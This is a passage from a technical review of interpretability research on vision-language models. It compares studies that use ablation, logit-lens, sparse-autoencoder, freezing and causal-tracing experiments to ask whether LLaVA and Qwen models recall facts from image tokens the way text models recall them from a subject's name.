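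The row for the object's interior shows how redundant the information is, since the models classified objects almost as well with only the outermost layer of object tokens left. InternVL3.5 has another kind of redundancy because it receives each image twice, as a small overview and as detailed tiles. Replacing the object only in the overview reduced classification by 9.5 points, and replacing it only in the tiles reduced it by 6.6. Replacing it in both reduced classification by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate reductions. Information about an object can therefore sit in more than one place, and an experiment that damages only one of them will underestimate how much the model depends on that information.

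Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the object tokens among themselves, so that a different vector could come last and draw on all the others. Classification hardly changed in any of the three models. Even shuffling all the image tokens lowered InternVL3.5's classification accuracy by only about two points and didn't lower LLaVA-1.5's at all, although localisation collapsed. No particular object token therefore seems to have the role in recognising a category that the last token has in a name. Recognising an individual landmark, which these tests didn't cover, could still depend on the arrangement of its parts.

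Models rely much less on an object's tokens to answer some other questions about it. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, for example to its left or behind it. Replacing the first object's tokens with average tokens reduced the model's accuracy at drawing a box around it from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the relation only fell from 96.1% to 94.8%. One possible reason is that the patch of average tokens still marks where the object was. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are less informative because it scored 24.8% on a four-way choice, about chance, before any tokens were replaced.

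### What the high-norm tokens contain

High-norm tokens can carry information about an object's category, and the ablations don't rule this out. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on CLIP's tokens to distinguish ten common object categories. It was right 86.5% of the time with the high-norm tokens and 51.2% with a random sample of ordinary ones. The language model in LLaVA-7B gave each high-norm token about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token. Given only the high-norm tokens, the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole. It did better on questions about local details without those tokens.

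Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They averaged CLIP's high-norm tokens within each image and found that the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across 1,000 images, so they regard these tokens as mostly redundant placeholders. Removing the tokens only changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got a similar result with another LLaVA model. They moved the high-norm activity into an extra token that the language model never received, and the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

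Both sides could be right. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ by about 14% of their length, because √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. When the vectors are unusually long, this difference can be large enough for a probe to find the object's category. The backbone may not need this information when the object tokens also provide it.

Looking for high-norm tokens may also be the wrong way to find global information. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) finds that image encoders represent the main subject through background patches more generally, and that high norms aren't the root cause. If so, removing the high-norm tokens would leave much of the global information in place. Replacing the tokens of an object and their neighbours also leaves much of it in place, yet the models usually failed to identify the object after that.

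### Visual evidence is not a stored fact

All of these ablations change the backbone's input, before any of its MLPs has processed an image token. They correspond to the corrupted run in causal tracing, without the restorations that show where the model retrieves a fact. Removing the tower's tokens removes the evidence that identifies the tower, so the model's failure doesn't show whether it would have linked the tower to Seattle at those tokens, at the words of the question or at the last token. The tasks didn't require such a link either, since none asked for a further fact about an individual person, building or painting. Neo and colleagues studied the later processing separately, with the logit lens and attention knockout.

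*CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested what the backbone of video models gets from object tokens by replacing the tokens of an object, such as a towel, with the average image token. In one model, accuracy on open questions fell to 17.3% of its original level. Putting the word vector for "towel" at those positions instead restored accuracy to 82.9%, while inserting the wrong word made the answers worse. For these questions, the object's name could supply most of what the model needed from the object tokens.

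Suppose a model shown a photograph of the Space Needle can't say where the tower is, but can when the same substitution replaces the tower's image tokens with its name. That would mean the backbone already contained the fact, but the model failed to retrieve it when given the image tokens.

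## How image tokens change from layer to layer

If refine-then-extract holds for images, the object tokens in a photograph of the Space Needle should become more similar to words about the tower from layer to layer, as the vector for "iPod Classic" did in GPT-2. Those words should eventually include ones that express facts about it, such as "Seattle".

### What the projector produces

In LLaVA models, the image tokens that the projector produces are nearly at right angles to most word vectors. Venhoff and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through three LLaVA models, sampled 10,000 image tokens from each model and compared them with the backbone's word vectors. The mean absolute cosine similarity was about 0.06 to 0.08, where 0 means that two vectors are at right angles and 1 means that they lie along the same line. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine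 similarity of √(2 / (π × 4096)), or about 0.012, so image tokens are not completely unrelated to words.

Venhoff and colleagues take this as evidence that the backbone's early recall mechanism doesn't engage with images. The average alone can't establish that, because the vector for "tower" is probably also at a wide angle to most other words in the vocabulary, and it still works as a word. It matters more whether each image token has at least one close neighbour that fits its patch.

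Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, looked for such neighbours in 15 vision-language models. For nine of these, they trained only a projector and left the encoder and language model unchanged. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the patch. The standard was generous, since a word could name something visible in the patch, express a related idea or describe something elsewhere in the picture. With OLMo-7B as the language model, 34–62% of image tokens had a fitting neighbour among the word vectors, compared with fewer than 20% with Qwen2-7B.

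Their own method compares image tokens with words in context. They ran nearly three million short descriptions of image regions through each language model and stored vectors for the words at eight layers. For instance, a patch of a church tower matched the model's vector for "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks. On average across all the models and layers, this method made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for plain word vectors and 24% for the logit lens. A projector at the very start of its training scored about 12%, which roughly indicates how often the judge accepts a chance match.

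Image tokens at the backbone's input most closely resembled text representations from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. The projector seems to produce something like a word that the backbone has already processed in context. This is plausible because an image token has already passed through all of CLIP.

Image tokens that resemble text from a later layer could also be a problem for recall. The MLP in layer 3 learned its keys from text that had passed through two layers, so it may not respond to a vector that resembles text from layer 12, even if a researcher can tell what the vector means by using a large library of comparisons.

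### Reading image tokens with the logit lens

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 COCO images, each with an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. For each image, they found the layer at which the most object tokens had the object's class as their top word. At that layer, this was true of 23.7% of the object tokens on average. The layer itself averaged 25.7 out of 33 (the model has 32 layers, so the count seems to include the input). In Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 images, the averages were 6.5% of object tokens and layer 25.1 out of 29.

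These figures leave out some correct readings. On a patch of a patterned sweater, the top words included "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross", which describe the pattern without naming the class. On a child's face, the lens gave "look" and "gaz", and on some patches showing the words "year" and "month", it gave the Chinese or Korean equivalents. However, Neo and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each image, so the share at any one fixed layer can't be higher than 23.7% and is probably lower.

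Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, got a much lower figure from 500 COCO images. They applied the model's output layer to 173,173 image tokens from the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only 2.03% had a correct object word in first place. The two studies measured quite different things:

| | Neo and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Neo and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-2B | Cho and Kim, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
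| Tokens counted | Object | Object | All, including background |
| Layer | Best for each image | Best for each image | Last |
| Correct word | The object's class | The object's class | Any labelled object in the image, or a synonym |
| Correct in first place | 23.7% | 6.5% | 2.03% |

Counting the background lowers the share, since a patch of wall is unlikely to produce the name of an object. The last layer is also an odd place to look because, as *ShortV* (2025) points out, its changes to the image tokens can't affect the output. The model predicts the next word from the last token alone. The type of model probably matters too, since both Qwen models score well below LLaVA.

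Cho and Kim also show that when a correct word ranks low in the full vocabulary of 151,665 entries, the information isn't necessarily missing. When they compared only 176 object words, a correct word came first for 40.44% of the same tokens. If an image contains three of the 62 object categories in that list, about eight or nine of the 176 words are correct, and a random choice would be right about 5% of the time. A general bias towards a common label such as "person" could account for part of the difference. A correct word was in the top 30 of the 176 for 89.24% of the tokens, but this is weaker evidence because a random ordering would put at least one there about 80% of the time.

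### Do the image tokens become more like language?

The logit lens results suggest that image tokens become more like words as they pass through the backbone. But the lens can fail in early layers even on text, so the tokens could become more readable just because they are getting closer to the end of the network.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Other researchers had already trained one for every layer of the text-only model Gemma-2-2B and written descriptions of the features. Venhoff and colleagues connected CLIP to the instruction-tuned version of that model and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model didn't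 change, its dictionaries still applied, and the projector had to express images through features that the model already used for text.

They made three measurements at the image tokens:

- The reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between a vector and its rebuilt version.
- The share of the dictionary's features that were active.
- How often a description of one of the three strongest features matched something in the image, as judged by GPT-4o. They left out features that fire on a large share of inputs.

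In early layers, the dictionaries reconstructed the image tokens poorly and the feature descriptions seldom matched the picture. Over the following layers, the reconstruction error and the number of active features fell, and the descriptions matched the picture much more often. All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that point.

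This seems to contradict Krojer and colleagues, who could interpret most image tokens from the input onwards. But Venhoff and colleagues compared each image token with text at the same layer, while Krojer and colleagues allowed matches from any layer they had stored. If an image token at layer 2 resembles text from layer 12, a dictionary for layer 2 will reconstruct it poorly, but a search across layers will still find a good match. Vector length may also contribute to the difference in results. Neo and colleagues note that image tokens typically have much longer vectors than text tokens, which can inflate squared distance but doesn't affect cosine similarity.

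On this reading, part of the apparent refinement happens because the text vectors used as the reference change. They become more abstract from layer to layer until they reach the same stage as the image tokens, which may not have changed much. Krojer and colleagues find that image tokens change very little across layers, and *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found the same and suggested skipping some computation at those positions. However, this can only be a partial explanation, because the middle layers in Krojer and colleagues' matches come earlier, relative to network depth, than layer 18 of 26, and the models differ.

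### Holding the image tokens still

Cohen and colleagues tested whether models need the changes between layers, which a lens can't show, by preventing those changes. They asked three models to name the celebrity, landmark, logo or painting in a picture, using only entities that each model normally names correctly. They took the vectors at the image positions from one source layer and reused them in every later layer up to layer 20. The question tokens could still attend to the image, but neither attention nor the MLPs could update the image tokens.

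Two of the models were versions of LLaVA-MORE, which combines the LLaVA design with a newer backbone, Llama 3.1. When Cohen and colleagues froze the image tokens from layer 0, the version with an encoder called SigLIP still named almost 50% of the entities. The version with CLIP named over 30%. (The gap in absolute numbers is smaller, because the SigLIP version normally names 660 entities and the CLIP version 844.)

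LLaVA-1.5-7B depended more on processing at the image positions than the LLaVA-MORE models did. It needed 4 to 10 more layers to reach the same results, and it matched those models only when the freeze began at layer 13. Each additional layer of processing let it name more entities.

So the LLaVA-MORE backbones can name many famous subjects without first refining the image tokens. The projector's output already contains enough information to identify the subject, and the backbone can do the remaining processing at the question tokens or the last token. If anything, the experiment underestimates how much information that output contains. The attention heads in layer 15 normally receive image tokens that 14 layers have processed. When they receive unprocessed tokens instead, the model may fail because the tokens are in the wrong format, even if they do identify the subject.

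However, Cohen and colleagues let the image tokens update again after layer 20, and in a separate test the CLIP version's answer still depended on those tokens until about layer 24. Some of that version's correct answers could therefore come from this late processing.

The freezing experiment also tested only whether the model could name the subject, whereas Geva and colleagues measured recall of a fact about the subject when they gave attention an early version of the subject's vector. Naming the Space Needle from frozen image tokens doesn't show where the model would retrieve the city it is in.

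### Refinement without new facts

The changes at the image positions help, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it is much less clear what they consist of. A vector can come closer to the word "tower" because an MLP added something from its weights, because attention brought in evidence from neighbouring patches, or because a layer converted information that was already there into a more usable form. The freezing experiment blocks all three at once, and the logit lens would show the same higher rank for "tower" in each case. None of this work therefore shows that MLPs add facts to the object tokens.

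The timing is also evidence against the idea that the model reads the answer from refined, word-like image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, those tokens are easiest to read as words around layer 25, but by then most of the image's influence on the answer is over. When Cohen and colleagues swapped in a different entity's image tokens, the swap stopped changing LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer at about layer 20.

Other models show a similar pattern. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) froze the image tokens after layer 24 in two types of model and found only small losses on four benchmarks, even though the image tokens normally change substantially in those layers. *ShortV* scored layers by how much their changes to the image tokens affected the output, using 2,000 captioning and question-answering examples. The first and the deep layers contributed least, so the useful changes seem to happen mostly in between.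 In every layer, changes to image tokens affected the output less than changes to text tokens.

The image still has some effect after the middle layers. Neo and colleagues found that stopping the last token from attending to the object in layers 21 to 31 reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance by about 7–11%. But the image tokens become most readable too late for this change to be the main preparation for the answer.

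It may instead be a side effect. The late layers of a language model turn each text vector into a prediction of the next word, and the same weights act on the image tokens, although no one uses the predictions made there. For a patch showing the printed word "couch", Krojer and colleagues' method gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", as if the model were about to continue the word or the phrase. The lens's output at an image token can therefore be a guess at what would follow rather than a description of the patch.

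Neo and colleagues saw something else that fits this explanation. In a picture of apples, some background tokens produced numbers under the logit lens that might have been a count of the apples. Replacing those tokens at the input didn't change the model's description of the picture, and the numbers still appeared, so the backbone had evidently computed them from other tokens.

### Properties other than the object's name

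If image tokens go through something like enrichment, they should contain more than the names of objects. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked for colour, material and shape in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 6,000 photographs of cluttered scenes. For a yellow car, for example, they applied the logit lens at every layer to the image tokens in the car's region and calculated what share of the other colours ranked below "yellow". They then trained a simple classifier on these scores.

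The classifier could tell correct attributes from incorrect ones very well. In LLaVA, the area under its ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for shape. In Qwen, it was 0.94 for colour and material and 0.87 for shape. Like Cho and Kim's result with a shorter list of words, this shows that comparing a few relevant alternatives can reveal information that a search through the whole vocabulary misses.

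The evidence generally became stronger towards the upper layers, but the timing varied by property and by model. In Qwen, the object's material was already easy to detect in the early layers, while the evidence for its colour and identity rose sharply near the final layer. In LLaVA, the evidence for the object's identity grew more gradually.

The models often had the needed information at the object tokens even when they answered incorrectly. The probes found evidence of both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers to attribute questions and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for probe errors, Veikherman and colleagues estimated that the true shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. They also increased the text tokens' attention to the object's region, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found this evidence and 12% of the others.

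In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) analysed image tokens without using words. They applied independent component analysis, which finds directions along which a set of vectors varies independently, to the image tokens of 740 COCO images at each layer of three models. Some directions corresponded to a kind of object, such as zebras or broccoli, others to a position in the image, and a few to a colour shared by different objects.

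Directions for objects were common in the shallow layers and rarer in the middle. They became common again in the deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3, but not in Qwen3-VL-8B, where directions for position increased instead. This doesn't look like steady refinement towards the object's name. The middle layers may still represent the object, since Kitano and colleagues point out that the same information could be spread over several directions. They counted a direction as object-selective if most of its 100 strongest tokens showed the same category, but those tokens could all come from one large zebra in one photograph.

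Colour, material, shape and position are visible in the picture, so finding "yellow" at the tokens of a yellow car shows that the backbone has kept visual evidence, but does not show that it has recalled anything about cars. Krojer and colleagues' library of phrases has a similar limit, because it consists of descriptions of what people could see in photographs. It has many phrases about towers with clocks, but it isn't designed to reveal when a tower was built or which city it is in.

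Applying Geva and colleagues' measure of enrichment to the image tokens of a landmark such as the Space Needle would match the experiments on text more closely. Even if "Seattle" appeared among the top-ranked words, it might have come from CLIP, whose training captions could easily have mentioned the city alongside the tower. To attribute the word to the backbone's MLPs, a researcher would have to show that it becomes more prominent from layer to layer, and that it stops doing so when the MLP outputs at those tokens are set to zero.

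## Whether MLP layers at the subject do the same work for images

If a backbone processes a photograph of the Space Needle as it does the name, MLPs at the tower's image tokens should supply facts about it. Restoring their outputs after damaging the photograph should then recover much of the lost answer, as Meng and colleagues found for names. Three groups have run experiments of this kind on LLaVA models, but they damaged different parts of the input and looked for effects at different tokens, so they weren't all testing the same thing. Their results look incompatible, with one group placing the important MLPs in layers 1 to 4, another in a sequence that starts at the object tokens, and the third only at the end of the prompt.

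### The first experiments

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP, a small vision-language model that uses cross-attention. They asked it about colours, with questions such as "What is the color of the animal?", and added noise to all 577 vectors from the image encoder. They then restored vectors at the question tokens one at a time. On average across 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder had much effect.

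Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might not combine the image with the question until the end, or that late layers might override earlier ones. Overriding is plausible in a cross-attention model, because the layers after a restored vector attend to the damaged image again. But the use of noise also partly explains the result. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues instead replaced the photograph with one that differed in one respect, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. They found clear effects from MLPs in BLIP's middle layers, whereas noise had revealed effects only in the last layer.

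They also traced LLaVA-1.5-7B with multiple-choice questions. The MLPs that mattered most were in the middle layers when they swapped the photograph, and in the early to middle layers when they swapped the answer options instead. The location of an effect therefore depends partly on which input differs between the two runs. Neither group restored outputs at the image tokens, so their results don't show what MLPs do at a pictured subject.

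### Three ways to damage the input

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, first tried the standard method on LLaVA. They added noise to the image tokens and to the words that refer to the image, such as "this building". Restoring MLP or attention outputs did not recover the answer, even when they restored ten layers at a time. In a talk on the same work, *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models* (2024), they suggest that the noise affects too many tokens, at least 576 compared with two to four for a name. Their method also restores only one position at a time. The last token of a name can hold most of what identifies the subject, but if a tower covers sixty image tokens, each one probably holds only a small part.

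Basu and colleagues changed the question while keeping the same image. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they changed "Which city is this building located in?" to ask about the Taj Mahal instead. The model no longer needs the photograph to answer, so the probability of "Seattle" should fall. In an example with a photograph of Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, replacing "this place" with "Paris city" lowered the probability of "Antarctica" from 0.86 to 0.003. They then copied MLP or attention outputs from the run with the original question into the run with the changed one, at one position and in one or more neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the original answer rose.

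Basu and colleagues built a set of about 9,700 questions, called VQA-Constraints, for these experiments. Some are general-knowledge questions about photographs, such as "What sport can you use this for?" Others ask for a film by the director in a photograph. Others adapt the prompts that Meng and colleagues used, replacing the subject's name with a photograph and a phrase like "this building". In most of the questions, GPT-4 marked the words that refer to the pictured subject, and the team checked the labels. Basu and colleagues call these words the "visual constraint", although they are part of the question rather than the image.

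Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, damaged the photograph itself. They took 500 COCO images and asked about objects that were present, in the form "Is there a dog in the image?", with an instruction to answer yes or no. Adding noise to the whole image lowered the probability of "yes". They then restored an output from the clean run and calculated a recovery rate, which is the share of the lost probability that comes back, as in Park and Jo's work on text. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the clean image, 0.5 for the noisy one and 0.6 after the restoration, the recovery rate is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 25%. Li and colleagues restored a whole group of tokens at a time, using seven groups:

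- image tokens before the object
- the object tokens
- image tokens after the object
- text tokens near the start of the question
- the object's name in the question
- text tokens near the end of the question
- the last token

The experiments covered attention outputs, MLP outputs and the full residual stream in each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, for a total of 3 × 32 × 7 = 672 restorations per question.

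Venhoff and colleagues applied noise at a later point, to the image tokens that enter the backbone. In text-only prompts, they applied it to the tokens of the subject's name. They used 100 questions per model that the model answered correctly, all about facts concerning subjects of Wikipedia images, such as the country where a glacier is. Instead of restoring outputs one by one, they used attribution patching. They measured the effect of the noise by the KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions for the next token. (This is a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.) The score of an MLP or attention output at token t combines the gradient G of this divergence in the noisy run with the output's values H in the two runs, summed over the dimensions d of the vector:

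score(t) = | Σ_d G(t, d) × (H_clean(t, d) − H_noisy(t, d)) |

A high score means that restoring the output should change the prediction a lot. Because the score uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the change would bring the prediction closer to the clean one. A restoration estimated to lower the divergence by 0.3 gets the same score, 0.3, as one estimated to raise it by 0.3. Venhoff and colleagues then combined the scores into three groups: the name or the image, the question, and the last token.

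The three designs and their results for LLaVA compare as follows:

| | Basu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Facts and general knowledge | Whether an object is present | Facts about an individual entity |
| What they damage | Words that refer to the image | Pixels of the whole photograph | All image tokens |
| What they measure | Rise in the answer's probability | Share of the lost "yes" probability regained | Estimated effect on the next-token prediction |
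| Tokens they treat as the subject | "This building" | Object tokens, with the object's name as a separate group | All image tokens |
| Where MLPs matter in LLaVA | Referring words, layers 1–4 | Object tokens, then the object's name, then the last token | Last token, middle to late layers |

### What they found

In LLaVA-7B, Basu and colleagues found the largest MLP effects in layers 1 to 4, at the referring words. Restoring a single layer could be enough to produce an effect. They also tested Vicuna, the text-only model that LLaVA's backbone comes from, on the same questions with the subject's name in the text. Vicuna's MLP effects were in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when they restored about five layers together. The highest probability they recovered was 0.86 in LLaVA and 0.39 in Vicuna. Early attention layers also had an effect in LLaVA, but it was weak when they restored only one.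 A second vision-language model, based on Phi-2, gave similar results.

Basu and colleagues conclude from this that vision-language models retrieve stored information from earlier layers than text-only models do, and need less of it. They also report that changing weights in these early MLPs can correct the model's answers.

Li and colleagues found that restoring MLP outputs had the most effect at the object tokens in the early layers, at the object's name in the question in the middle layers, and at the last token in the deep layers. Restoring the full residual stream showed a similar shift, from image tokens in layers 0 to 10 to the last token in layers 18 to 31.

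Attention had its strongest effect at the last token in the middle layers. Across 3,000 questions, attention from the last token to the object tokens and the object's name rose sharply at around layer 15. *V-SEAM* (2025) reports a compatible order for LLaVA, where the most influential attention layer at the last token was 16 and the most influential MLP layer was 18. The two were further apart in InstructBLIP, at layers 13 and 23.

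Li and colleagues also used the last token's outputs from influential layers to reduce errors about objects. Adding those outputs back in later layers raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on a difficult set of yes/no questions from 78.96% to 85.17%. Limiting the change to the first ten layers left accuracy at 78.46%. These results support the late part of their account, but the method doesn't alter the object tokens, so it doesn't test the early part.

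Venhoff and colleagues found two sites in the text-only backbones. The early site was at the subject's name and the later one was at the last token, in the middle to late layers. MLPs and attention both contributed at each site. With images, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE showed only the later site. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both, with the image tokens taking the place of the name. (For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text-only comparison was with Llama-2-7B-chat, whereas Basu and colleagues and Golovanevsky and colleagues give its backbone as Vicuna.)

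### Why the results for LLaVA differ

Basu and colleagues' method can't detect any effect at the image tokens. The question can't affect those tokens, so changing "this building" to "Taj Mahal" leaves every vector at the image positions unchanged. Copying a vector over an identical one changes nothing, so the measured effect would be zero even if the MLPs at the tower's tokens supplied every fact about the tower.

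The photograph also remains intact in the corrupted run, so the image tokens still contain the evidence that identifies the Space Needle. The restored MLP output may only need to make the model use that evidence again. In Vicuna, nothing else in the prompt identifies the tower once the name is gone, so the restored outputs have to bring back either its identity or the answer itself. This difference could explain why one layer is enough in LLaVA and why more of the probability returns, even if LLaVA doesn't store its facts any earlier or need fewer of them.

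Basu and colleagues' results for longer questions fit this explanation. Some of their questions include a condition in words, such as a film's year of release. When they damaged that condition, they had to restore at least six layers together, and the effects extended into the middle layers. Unlike the tower's identity, the year appears nowhere else in the input. So words that carry their own information behaved more like a name than "this building" did.

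The early MLPs may matter because they turn "Taj" and "Mahal" into the name of a famous building. Replacing one of their outputs with the output for "building" would interrupt that process, and the model would rely on the photograph again. To test this, one could take the restored output from a clean run with a different photograph. If the answer still returned to "Seattle", the output must have been making the model use the image, since it couldn't have contained facts about the Space Needle.

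Venhoff and colleagues damage the image but leave the question unchanged, so an MLP at the word "building" can produce a different output only if attention has already brought it information from the image. If early MLPs at the referring words were retrieving facts about the pictured tower, the question tokens should have had high scores in the early layers. They report no such scores in LLaVA. Together with Golovanevsky and colleagues' finding that changing the text moves the MLP effects to earlier layers, this suggests that layers 1 to 4 mostly process the phrase.

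Li and colleagues damaged the photograph instead of changing the words, which also explains the disagreement with their results. But it doesn't explain why they found early MLP effects at the object tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B while Venhoff and colleagues found none at the image tokens of the same model. The two studies used different questions, which may matter because the early layers could help to recognise a dog without helping to recall facts about it.

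The two studies also added noise at different points. Li and colleagues added it to the pixels, so CLIP and the projector still produced the vectors that reached the backbone, as they would for a grainy photograph. Venhoff and colleagues added it after the projector, which can produce vectors that no photograph would. They tried to limit this problem by choosing, for each model, the noise level that gave a KL divergence closest to 2. That level was six standard deviations of the input vectors for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only one for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where levels above two made the divergence impossible to calculate. The larger noise could have inflated Qwen's scores at the image tokens, but Gemma-3-12B also had the early site at a noise level of only two, the same as for the larger LLaVA models.

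Attribution patching could also have missed an early site in LLaVA. It calculates the gradient in the noisy run, where all the other image tokens are damaged too, so restoring one output might do little even if restoring many together would recover the answer. Basu and colleagues' failed experiment with noise used real restorations, but it doesn't settle the question because it apparently missed even the late effect at the last token, which Li and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both found. However, Venhoff and colleagues' method found an early site in two other vision-language models, so it can detect one when the subject is an image.

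### Naming an object

Li and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether MLPs at the object tokens help the model recognise a category. Restoring these MLPs' clean outputs in the noisy run can recover some of the model's confidence that an object is there. But those outputs may contain nothing that the MLPs added from their weights. Suppose an MLP simply multiplies its input x by 0.2. Restoring its output then adds 0.2 × x_clean, which contains evidence from the clean photograph, so the model may recognise the object again. The MLP would seem important even though it had only passed on a weaker copy of its input.

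Meng and colleagues addressed this problem for names by holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, but Li and colleagues report no equivalent test for images.

The yes/no questions add another difficulty because they already name the object, so the model only has to match the name to the image. Every correct answer in the tracing experiment is "yes", so a component that makes the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything would get a positive recovery rate. Comparing object tokens with other image tokens helps to control for this. However, *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced the image encoders of vision-language models and found that the tokens with large causal effects often lie outside the target region. Li and colleagues' comparison groups may therefore contain some of the relevant evidence.

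Several studies on making these models faster have removed computation at the image tokens, which tests whether the MLPs there are necessary. *ViCA* (2026) retrained a LLaVA-1.5 model so that its image tokens skipped every MLP in the backbone, and the retrained model scored close to the original on nine benchmarks. Retraining lets the rest of the network compensate, so an ordinary LLaVA model may still use these MLPs. *ViCA* also skipped some of them without retraining and concluded that only a few layers matter. These are most likely layers 5 to 11, since the text tokens draw on the image mainly in layers 7 to 11.

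Fan and colleagues likewise found that image tokens could bypass the first six layers with no loss on general tasks, and sometimes a small gain. They also found that removing the MLPs at the image tokens harmed performance on those tasks more than removing attention among them. They suggest that the MLPs may add knowledge relevant to the task, while CLIP has already largely combined the patches. This is one of the few results in which MLPs matter more than attention at the image tokens, although a drop in a benchmark score doesn't show what kind of information the MLPs added.

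An early MLP output can bring back some of the answer even if the model doesn't need it. This may explain why Li and colleagues found effects in early layers that a model can skip. The output can contain clean evidence about the dog that is also available from the projector. In Cohen and colleagues' freezing experiment, the projector's output was often enough for the model to name a familiar entity.

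The MLPs also change image tokens less than text tokens. *CAPA* (2026) compared the direction of each token's vector before and after adding the MLP output. For image tokens, the cosine similarity was above 0.96 in most layers, whereas text tokens changed more in the early and middle layers. *CAPA* argues that MLPs in the intermediate layers act on image tokens almost like linear functions, and that simpler linear steps could replace them. Such near-linear behavior doesn't look much like a store of facts, which would respond strongly to the Space Needle and hardly at all to other towers.

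But an MLP could add new information even when the similarity is 0.96. If it added a vector at right angles to its input and 29% as long, the similarity would be 1 / √(1 + 0.29²), or about 0.96. The same addition changes the direction of an image token less than that of a text token, because image tokens tend to have longer vectors. A linear function that works for most image tokens could still fail for the few that show a famous landmark.

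The backbone's first layers contribute little at the image tokens in *ShortV*, but they contribute a lot at the text tokens. LLaVA's short training probably doesn't fully explain this contrast, because *RedundancyLens* (2025) found layers where much of the MLP and attention computation on image tokens was unnecessary even in models such as Qwen2-VL, which was trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens of multimodal data. *RedundancyLens* suggests that image tokens need less processing because they have already been through an encoder.

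MLPs at the object tokens can help a model name an object, but the evidence doesn't show that they are as central there as they are at the tokens of a written name. A model can recognise many objects from the output of the encoder and projector, and much of the computation in the backbone's first layers seems optional.

### Recalling a fact about the subject

Venhoff and colleagues' results are the main evidence about facts that models learned in their ordinary training. They suggest that the three LLaVA models don't use early MLPs at the image tokens the way their backbones use them at a subject's name, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B may do so. But even in those two models, the early MLPs might identify the subject without supplying facts about it. Adding noise to a photograph of the Space Needle stops the model from recognising the tower, and so from answering "Seattle". An MLP that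 only helps to recognise the tower would therefore get a high score for the question about its city.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) came closer to repeating the experiment on names. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on profiles of invented people, which linked faces and names to facts such as a home city or an occupation. They then asked "Where does this person live?" and swapped the photograph for one of somebody else, or swapped the person's name in the text-only version. They restored outputs for all the image tokens, or all the name tokens, and measured the change in the log-probability of the full answer.

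The MLP effect was strongest at the name's tokens in layers 0 to 5 when the subject was given as a name, and at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 when it was given as a photograph. In both cases, attention had its largest effect at the last token in the middle to late layers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same general pattern after similar fine-tuning, although the exact layers differed.

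This is the best evidence that MLPs at image tokens can take part in factual recall. The experiment uses a swap instead of noise, measures the effects of restorations instead of estimating them, and asks questions that need more than a name. Because the people are invented, CLIP can't have learned where they live from its original training captions. But LLaVA learned these facts during fine-tuning with the photographs present, so its MLPs could learn to respond to those particular faces. By contrast, LLaVA's backbone learned about the Space Needle from text, before it received any image tokens. An MLP that retrieves a fact it learned with a photograph may still fail to retrieve, from an image, a fact it learned from text.

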